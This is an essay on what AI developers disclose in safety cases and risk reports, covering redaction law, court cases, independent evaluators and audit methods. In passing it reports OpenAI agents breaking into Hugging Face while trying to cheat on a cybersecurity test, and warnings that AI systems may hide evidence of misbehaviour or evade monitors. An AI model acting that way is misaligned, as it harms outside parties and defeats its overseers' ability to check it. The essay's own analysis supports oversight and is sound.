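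| Dangerous knowledge | The answers to a test about making a pathogen | Anyone who does not need them, including most of the developer's staff | Possibly decades |

A developer may keep safety information confidential for commercial or security reasons, and the reason affects who should see it. Information that gives a commercial advantage has to be kept from other AI companies. Yet those companies may be the first who should hear about a security weakness, because wording that gets past one company's monitor may also get past theirs. A developer that marks both kinds of information "confidential" leaves its competitors' users exposed. A regulator's lawyer could safely read about a cheaper test under a duty of confidentiality, but does not need to see a model's answers about a pathogen.

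Some information hardly fits any of the three reasons for redaction. Knowing a monitor's false-alarm rate does little to help a competitor build one or an attacker evade it. If a developer redacts the rate, readers should ask which reason applies.

A developer can also have more than one reason to withhold the same information. Musser explains that a company can use distillation to train a cheap imitation of a competitor's model from its inputs and outputs, which is mainly a commercial threat. He also describes data poisoning, in which attackers who know how a developer collects its data plant manipulated material online to make the model misbehave. A list of training sources could therefore interest both competitors and attackers. But outsiders can also use the list to assess the risk of poisoning, as Hattingh points out. Hiding it therefore does not clearly make the model safer.

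OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, a model released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. Users saw a summary of the reasoning instead. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring works better if the developer does not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unfiltered result.

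A developer has reason to keep the raw text from competitors, who could train their own models on it, and from ordinary users, because its content is unfiltered. Neither is a good reason to keep it from a safety researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and such a researcher could help with the monitoring.

OpenAI has since given different audiences different access to its models' reasoning. In 2025, ChatGPT users still saw summaries of it, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got access to GPT-5's reasoning for its evaluation. Two models that OpenAI released for public download that August came with their reasoning fully visible. With GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company published an assessment of how easy the model's reasoning is to monitor, which gives readers some of the safety information without the raw text.

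### What California and New York let developers redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The Act allows redactions "that are necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers may also redact information to protect public safety, US national security or their own cybersecurity, or to comply with federal or state law.

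A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the explanation need not reveal the secret. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

The Act lets a developer redact a trade secret regardless of the public's need to know, even if the secret is a testing procedure that provides the only good evidence that a model is safe. Shortly before the bill became law, Hattingh proposed that trade secrecy should not justify a redaction if the public needed the information to be "reasonably" informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety, and a legislature could exempt model weights altogether.

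Developers can also avoid redactions by writing less. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, so a developer that leaves the new testing procedure out of its summary has no redaction to explain. The Act prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A summary that misleads by omission might break that rule, but an enforcer would first have to find out what was missing.

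Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't get these summaries through a records request because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. In a post for the American University Business Law Review, Martinez reads the redaction rule as covering only published documents, so developers presumably cannot black out passages in what they send to the state.

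Martinez also raises the problem of other companies' secrets. A developer may have tested its model with a contractor's confidential data, but the trade-secret ground refers only to the developer's own secrets. To redact the contractor's data, the developer would have to argue that doing so is necessary to comply with another law. It may breach its contract by redacting too little or face a penalty for redacting too much. The safety case's author can avoid much of this by agreeing with contractors, before testing starts, on what the safety case may disclose.

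Sources disagree somewhat about how much checking SB 53 provides. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies have the power to verify it. Both descriptions could be accurate, since government bodies may have the power to check without using it regularly.

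New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended redaction rule is close to California's. It allows redactions on the same grounds and requires developers to describe and justify them where possible (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers must also keep the unredacted information for five years (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

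The original version also allowed redactions to protect employees' or customers' privacy, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended version does not list privacy as a separate ground for redaction. A developer that wants to remove a user's chat from a published document would probably have to show that privacy law requires it.

### Confidentiality in Europe

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires regulators and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request "only data that is strictly necessary for the assessment of the risk" an AI system poses and for the exercise of their powers. Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this standard is too demanding for regulators, because the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and companies can delay an investigation just by asserting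 confidentiality.

Gauci overstates this somewhat. Article 78 binds the people who receive the information. It gives companies no general right to refuse a valid request, and the AI Office can enforce requests about general-purpose models with fines. But Gauci is right that Article 78 has no detailed procedure for settling disputes, and a company with good lawyers could argue for months about whether the requested information is necessary.

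Gauci also objects that the AI Act does not distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does make this distinction. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their safety framework and model reports, and may redact the reports only where national-security law requires it. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may omit anything that would weaken a safeguard, as well as sensitive commercial information, a wider category than trade secrets. A planned release date, for example, might be commercially sensitive without meeting the legal test for a trade secret.

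Someone affected by a decision may be entitled to more information than the public gets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. She asked how the check had worked, and the credit-scoring company cited trade secrecy. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough.

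The company could still argue that some of the information was a trade secret, but it had to give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh her rights against the company's. The Court also rejected national rules that normally put business secrets ahead of a person's right to an explanation.

The ruling is narrower than the general presumption in favour of transparency that Gauci sees in it. It concerns a person's right under data-protection law to understand an automated decision about herself, so it doesn't entitle a pedestrian to read a robotaxi company's safety case. It might help a chatbot user whose account the software closed with no human involved, if losing the account affected them significantly. The company would have to explain what the system did with that user's data, but not how to evade the system.

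### Waymo and xAI go to court

In January 2022 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of a permit application secret. Someone had requested the documents under the state's public records law and challenged Waymo's redactions. Some of the disputed passages described how its driverless cars would handle emergencies and how the company would respond to collisions. Waymo argued that competitors could use them. In February a judge in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction against their release.

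Competitors might have learned something from the passages, but ambulance crews and residents had good reasons to want to know what a driverless car does in an emergency. The department had the full text throughout, so the case was only about what the public could read. Because the order was preliminary, it only weakly supports a general claim that emergency procedures are trade secrets.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much broader claim in December 2025 when it sued to block California's AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Hattingh lists what it must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their scale, how the developer collected and processed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, and it reaches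 back to models released since 2022.

xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that its sources, the sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning data were all secrets. SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data* quotes its main example: if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset".

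Companies can argue in court that compulsory publication takes their property. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. A company can argue that a disclosure law completely destroys the value of its trade secret. Hattingh knows of no successful claim of this kind over trade secrets, although Musser notes that one judge accepted the argument in a tobacco case. More often, a court weighs the company's economic loss, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and whether the company could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret.

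The ruling in *Monsanto* depended largely on companies' expectations. Pesticide companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about their products. For some years the law promised to keep certain data secret, and the Court held that breaking that promise could be a taking that required compensation. But once the law made clear that the agency might disclose the data, a company that submitted its data to register a product knew the terms. Disclosure could then "hardly be called a taking", in the Court's words as quoted in Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*.

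In the tobacco case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court went further and struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients if doing so could reduce health risks. Hattingh explains that the state had not promised secrecy, but the court inferred an expectation of it from a long tradition of letting companies keep their ingredients secret. Musser adds that the law offered companies no way to claim compensation and that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was a taking. The case shows that the takings argument can succeed, but gives little guidance on when.

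xAI lost its request for a preliminary injunction against AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. Judge Jesus Bernal found that it relied on "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" and had not shown that the law would make it reveal any trade secrets. He also wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". To get the injunction, it had to show that it was likely to win.

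The ruling seems right on the evidence xAI offered. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of their training data, which made it harder to argue that a similar summary would ruin xAI. A company in this position has to describe a secret to prove that disclosure would destroy it, but courts can examine the evidence in private.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It also argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. California's reply, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), is that facts to help consumers compare products are "classic commercial speech", which governments have more freedom to regulate. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and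 climate change, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The hearing did not decide the appeal, and AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

The court's climate ruling of 9 November was less favourable to disclosure than this suggests. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that California can for now require companies to report emissions from their own operations. The court blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risk because they probably violate the First Amendment.

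A summary of training data is like the emissions figures, since both state facts about what a company has done. A safety case is more like the risk assessment, because its author has to judge what might happen. A law requiring developers to publish complete safety cases could therefore face a stronger First Amendment challenge than AB 2013. Hattingh thinks legislators can meet such objections by requiring only factual commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to safety. But readers of a safety case often most need to examine the judgements that connect the facts.

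SB 53 is less exposed to a takings challenge because it exempts trade secrets. But the exemption could make the law harder to tighten. Hattingh worries that developers will come to expect permanent secrecy, and the tobacco case shows that a court may protect an expectation even if nobody made a promise. To prevent that expectation, a legislature could state now that it may later require disclosure of information essential to public safety. Musser also suggests giving companies a way to claim compensation, so that a successful claim would cost the state money but not invalidate the whole law.

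### What secrecy rewards and what it hides

The best argument for secrecy is that it gives companies a reason to invest in safety methods. Suppose a new testing procedure costs £10 million to develop and would save each developer £8 million. No developer would build it just for its own use. But if the inventor could keep it secret and license it to two others for £3 million each, it would gain £4 million overall. If the law made the inventor publish the procedure, the others would copy it for free, so a company that cared only about money would never develop it.

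Companies have other reasons to invest in safety, including the fear that one developer's disaster will damage the whole industry. Governments and charities can also pay for methods that everyone may use. The argument that secrecy financially rewards investment is therefore stronger for keeping an expensive method secret for a time than for keeping every method secret permanently. It does not support hiding how often a safeguard fails, because there is no reason to reward a developer for those failures.

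Requiring developers to publish every failed test might also discourage them from looking for problems, because they could protect their reputations by running fewer tests or writing less down. This is a good reason to let teams discuss early results in confidence. The reason is weaker once a developer relies on the tests to justify releasing a model, because readers then need to know about the failures as well as the successes.

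Secrecy can also protect a weak argument from criticism. Feakins and colleagues could point out a missing step between the evidence and the claim about cyberattacks in a frontier safety case only because the developer had published the case. If it had been redacted, readers might have assumed that the missing reasoning was in the redacted text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that companies building AI should not also decide what the public gets to know about it.

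Undisclosed training data can make test results look better than they are. In a brief supporting AB 2013, AI researchers and two non-profits warn that it can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, so a high score may reflect memorization. If a safety case cites the score without ruling this out, outsiders cannot detect the gap from the score alone.

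Musser cautions against treating disclosure as the answer to every problem. Governments can set numerical standards for how a product performs without making anyone publish how it works. For example, a city could limit a robotaxi company's injuries per million miles and count them without seeing any code. This works much less well for the risks in most frontier safety cases, such as pandemics, because regulators can't wait for the harm to happen and then measure it. Without a record of outcomes, they have to examine the developer's reasoning.

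American law protects some kinds of commercial secret more than others. Baker Botts notes that the National Transportation Safety Board may disclose accident data even if it includes trade secrets, while the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies manufacture drugs. An author could draw a similar line in a safety case by publishing how often a safeguard fails but not how it is built. The testing procedure in Hattingh's example is harder to classify, because it is both a valuable method and the main reason to believe the result.

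## Deciding what to disclose, to whom, and who checks

If a testing procedure is too valuable to publish, a developer can still show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Safety case writers therefore rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can decide what to disclose passage by passage, in five steps.

1. Split the case into items small enough that each has one main reason for secrecy, or none. "How well the filter works" is too broad, because it covers a success rate, the prompts that testers used to measure it and the model's answers to those prompts.
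2. Next to each item, name the reason for withholding it: commercial advantage, security against attackers or dangerous knowledge. An item with no reason is public.
3. Choose the widest audience that the reason allows. The usual candidates are the public, customers who build products on the model, an auditor and a regulator.
4. Write down what everyone outside that audience gets instead, such as a rounded figure or the auditor's conclusion.
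5. Give each secret a date or event that will make someone reconsider it.

"Customers" is a less private audience than it sounds. A developer with thousands of customers should assume that anything it tells them will leak.

The author should then read all the public items together, as a competitor or attacker would. If the author publishes that a filter blocks 94% of attacks across two equally common types and 99% of the first type, anyone can work out that it blocks 89% of the second.

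### One safeguard, item by item

The table applies these steps to an invented filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

| Item | Reason to withhold it | Widest audience | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall results: the filter blocked 940 of 1,000 attack prompts and 30 of 1,000 harmless questions | None | Public | |
| Accounts on which the filter does not run | Security, until the developer closes the gap | Auditor and regulator at once, the public after the repair | A statement that coverage is incomplete |
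| Harmless research topics that the filter often blocks | Security, but only slightly | Customers | The overall rate of wrongful blocking |
| Success rate for each type of threat | Security: it points to the weakest spot | Auditor and regulator | The auditor's view of whether the weakest result is good enough |
| Prompts that got past the filter | Security, until the developer fixes them | Auditor, regulator and other developers' security staff | How many testers found and how many still work |
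| How the developer trained the filter | Commercial advantage | Auditor, and the regulator if it needs to know | A general description |
| Test questions about pathogens, with the model's unfiltered answers | Dangerous knowledge | A few vetted biologists working for the auditor or regulator | Who wrote the questions and what the biologists concluded |

Developers will probably be most tempted to hide the second item, because a gap in coverage is embarrassing as well as dangerous. Anthropic did disclose such a gap in its August 2026 risk report. Its filters against biological misuse had been off for some chats starting in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap ended in April 2026, so attackers could no longer exploit it by the time the public learned of it. Under the scheme in the table, an auditor and a regulator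 would have learned of it as soon as staff did.

### Four tests for the public version

Porter and colleagues apply transparency to the assurance process as well as to the system, so the public version has to explain how the developer reached its conclusion. PRAISE has four tests of good communication, quantity, quality, relevance and manner, which go back to the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. Here are two drafts about the filter:

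- Draft A: "Our industry-leading safeguards block the vast majority of harmful biological requests."
- Draft B: "In July the filter blocked 940 of 1,000 attack prompts written by outside biologists, and 30 of 1,000 harmless biology questions. It does not yet run on every account. We have withheld the 60 prompts that got through because they could help someone evade it. Our auditor has read them."

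**Quantity** means giving readers as much as they need and no more. Draft A gives no figures, while B gives enough to show that about one attack in 17 succeeded. **Quality** means saying only what the author believes and can support. Calling a filter "industry-leading" requires a comparison with other companies' filters, which few developers have.

**Relevance** would rule out a paragraph on how many biologists the company employs, unless the paragraph also explained what they had checked. **Manner** means being clear and orderly. "60 of 1,000 attacks succeeded" is easier to use than "Attack success fell by a factor of three", because the reader has to know the starting rate to interpret the second statement.

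Draft B could still mislead. If 50 of the 60 successful prompts were about one family of viruses, readers would wrongly assume that the filter works equally well on every topic. The author can't name the family without helping attackers, but can add that the failures were concentrated in one area and that the auditor knows which.

### Trusting a document with gaps in it

Readers can't judge a missing passage, so they need an independent reviewer who has read it and is free to say whether it matters. Anthropic has tried this with its risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of the company's models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and one by METR. METR (2025) had read both the full and redacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance.

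METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR asked what Anthropic had removed and how much, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether the missing passages bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought that publishing any of the five would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

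Most of the information that changed METR's mind was outside the redactions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers were reassuring, others less so. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them, and staff had given those only a basic check. It also told METR about methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The problems had probably inflated the model's score, so METR found the model slightly less worrying but became slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

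A report with no redactions can withhold more than a redacted one. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not consider whether leaving this material out was appropriate, though it did conclude that the section failed to support its own conclusion, partly because the survey was small and badly framed. A reviewer's statement should therefore cover evidence that never entered the document as well as passages the developer removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on four companies' internal AI agents, offers a useful model by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

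By November 2026, METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and had concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR was allowed to say so, and the German version printed in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* also refers readers to a table of the key evidence METR could and could not discuss.

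Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. These are reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, but Anthropic could still show it to a second reviewer on the same terms as METR. A second opinion would be useful because METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

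The redactions also covered important information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other private data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company might already have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

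That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, offers only weak support for outside review. Version 3.0, from February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of these reports, and points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. An author should therefore cite a review that has taken place, with its date and terms, rather than the policy.

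### Six days at OpenAI

Independent review is hardest after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved.

Reuters reports that the researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told the company, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

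The three reviewers also could not read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An author who cites such a review should say how much of the record a person read.

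OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. Apart from that, by their account, the report lost no material that mattered to its conclusions. They still endorsed what they had found, and they spoke well of the access OpenAI gave them in the end. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

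The researchers deserve credit for disclosing that they softened some of their wording, but readers can't correct for it because they don't know which sentences were softened. Editorial control would not have solved the problem either. The researchers didn't need to be told to soften anything, because they wanted developers to keep inviting people like them. Reviewers could partly remedy this by giving the draft they wrote before the company commented to a regulator or another third party, who could compare it with the published version.

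### The argument over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer's organisation with access to its non-public systems and records. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, and wrote that assessors should have "editorial independence". This was a change from June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post about its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

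Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

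Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, did not meet that last condition. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, with which Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic also said it would pay for the work directly. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. He is right, and these financial ties give people reason to doubt Faculty's reports.

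Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one lab could take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at a competitor at the same time. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

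Each company disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

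The two accounts are largely compatible. If a company can remove the evidence for a conclusion by calling it "confidential", it doesn't need to approve the conclusion itself. How much control the company has depends on how narrowly the contract defines "confidential".

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR reported in an August update that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But barring evaluators from working at two labs would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and prevent anyone from comparing the labs from the inside.

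OpenAI also fired three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding assessors. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff who saw this happen may well decide to say less.

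Both companies have since announced terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes Anthropic's 15 October agreement with METR. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* details the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares three of the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
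|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, data and records; OpenAI chooses which staff to make available | Selected models and documents; approved staff |
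| Publication | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| If the company withholds something | METR can say that the cuts are excessive | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | |

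OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for an assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a check on OpenAI.

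On paper, Anthropic's terms come fairly close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. Thezvi points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat system, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors can see and whom they can meet. Both criticisms are right, although OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and no law required it to give assessors any access.

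One rule in Apollo's agreement could be useful elsewhere. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This prevents one person's mistaken remark from becoming a finding. It also lets OpenAI easily delay an awkward finding, though readers could learn something from repeated refusals.

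### Making the check compulsory

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, did not change that. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the single-page accord does not say how to carry it out, and Trump calls the accord "morally binding". OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, but the accord is so vague that almost any agreement seems to fulfil it.

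Some American states want to make disclosure a legal duty. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment. In Illinois, SB 315 adds outside audits to the duty to disclose. Two California bills address the auditors. The 2025 text of SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and that developers with a certificate receive some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and creating a way to report misconduct.

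A statutory right of access would have helped the Hugging Face investigators more than any promise of editorial independence, because auditors with a legal right of access don't depend on being invited back. But mandatory audits can still fail if developers choose and pay their auditors, because lenient auditors will get more work. Legal protection for certified products gives developers even more reason to choose them. A register identifies auditors and lets a regulator remove dishonest ones, but it doesn't ensure that the rest are competent. The regulator could reduce the incentive for leniency by assigning auditors from the register and paying them from a levy on developers.

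There is also no settled standard for auditing AI, so evaluators often have to invent the test, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against detailed rules. In the older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that developers give it access and free use of their models. An author should describe what METR did in each case and avoid the word "audited" unless METR uses it.

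### Proving a claim without showing the document

Some technical methods let a developer prove something about a secret without revealing it. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Anyone with the same file can recalculate the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it or make a different file that matches it.

On the day it releases a model, the developer publishes the fingerprint of its full safety case. If a regulator obtains the case two years later, it can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether anyone has changed a word. The developer can also fingerprint each redacted passage separately, which lets it release one passage later and prove that it was in the original. It has to add a long random string to each passage first. Otherwise, if the redacted text were a whole-number percentage, anyone could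 try every value from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Hashes also make sampling more trustworthy. Suppose a developer reports the results of 10,000 tests and publishes a hash of every record. The auditor then picks 300 records at random and compares them with the raw output. If the developer has misreported 1% of the tests, the chance that all 300 records are accurate is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one false record while reading only 3% of them. If just ten records are false, the chance of catching one falls to about 26%, and those ten might be the only ones that matter.

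A **zero-knowledge proof** can show that a particular model, identified by its fingerprint, got a particular score on a test, without revealing the model's weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes it impractical for routine use on the largest models. A **secure enclave**, a protected part of a computer chip, needs less computing power. An auditor's test can run there on a developer's model, so that the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

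These methods prove that a file is unchanged or that a calculation took place. They can't show that the test was good, that the developer didn't run it 20 times and report the best result, or that "acceptably safe" follows from the score. They also depend on when the developer takes the fingerprint. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators needed transcripts of what the agents had done, and METR has since warned that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The developer therefore has to take the fingerprints on a machine that the agents can't reach, and to do so while the agents work, because a fingerprint taken the next morning would prove only that nobody had altered the record since then.

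## Recording the trade-off and reopening it

A fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered a safety case, but readers also need the case to explain why the developer chose one option over another. An author can do this with a short entry for each trade-off, next to the safeguard that causes it. The entry has seven parts:

1. The claim: what the author considers acceptable, for which system and for how long.
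2. The options rejected, including doing nothing, measured in the same way as the chosen one.
3. Who loses, and by how much.
4. The evidence.
5. The dissent, with the developer's answer.
6. The person accountable, who must have the power to reverse the decision.
7. The conditions that reopen the decision, and what happens if nobody acts on them.

### An entry for a conversation monitor

This example uses the invented chatbot with 10 million users, 100 of them dangerous, and assumes the earlier figures cover one year. The names and test results are also invented.

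| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | During 2027, it is acceptable for staff to read chats that two automated checks have flagged for violence, and to tell the police about credible threats. |
| Options rejected | No staff review: staff read nobody's chats, and no threat reaches the police. Stricter monitor, one check: staff read 1,060 people's chats, 60 of them dangerous. Looser monitor, one check: 10,090 people, 90 of them dangerous. The chosen option, the looser monitor with two checks: 1,085 people, 85 of them dangerous. |
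| Who loses | 1,000 harmless users whose chats staff read, ten of whom the company reports to the police. Possible victims of the 15 dangerous users whom the checks miss. All users, because software scans their chats. People in distress who now say less (number unknown). |
| Evidence | In a trial, the second check wrongly cleared two of 36 known threats that the first had flagged. The number of dangerous users is an estimate and could be anywhere from ten to 1,000. |
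| Dissent | Two of nine panel members say that people in distress will stop writing honestly. The company has no answer yet and will survey users by June. The head of privacy wants staff to delete cleared chats the same day. The company keeps them for 30 days so that an auditor can check a sample. |
| Accountable | Ruth Adeyemi, head of user safety, who can switch the monitor off without asking anyone. |
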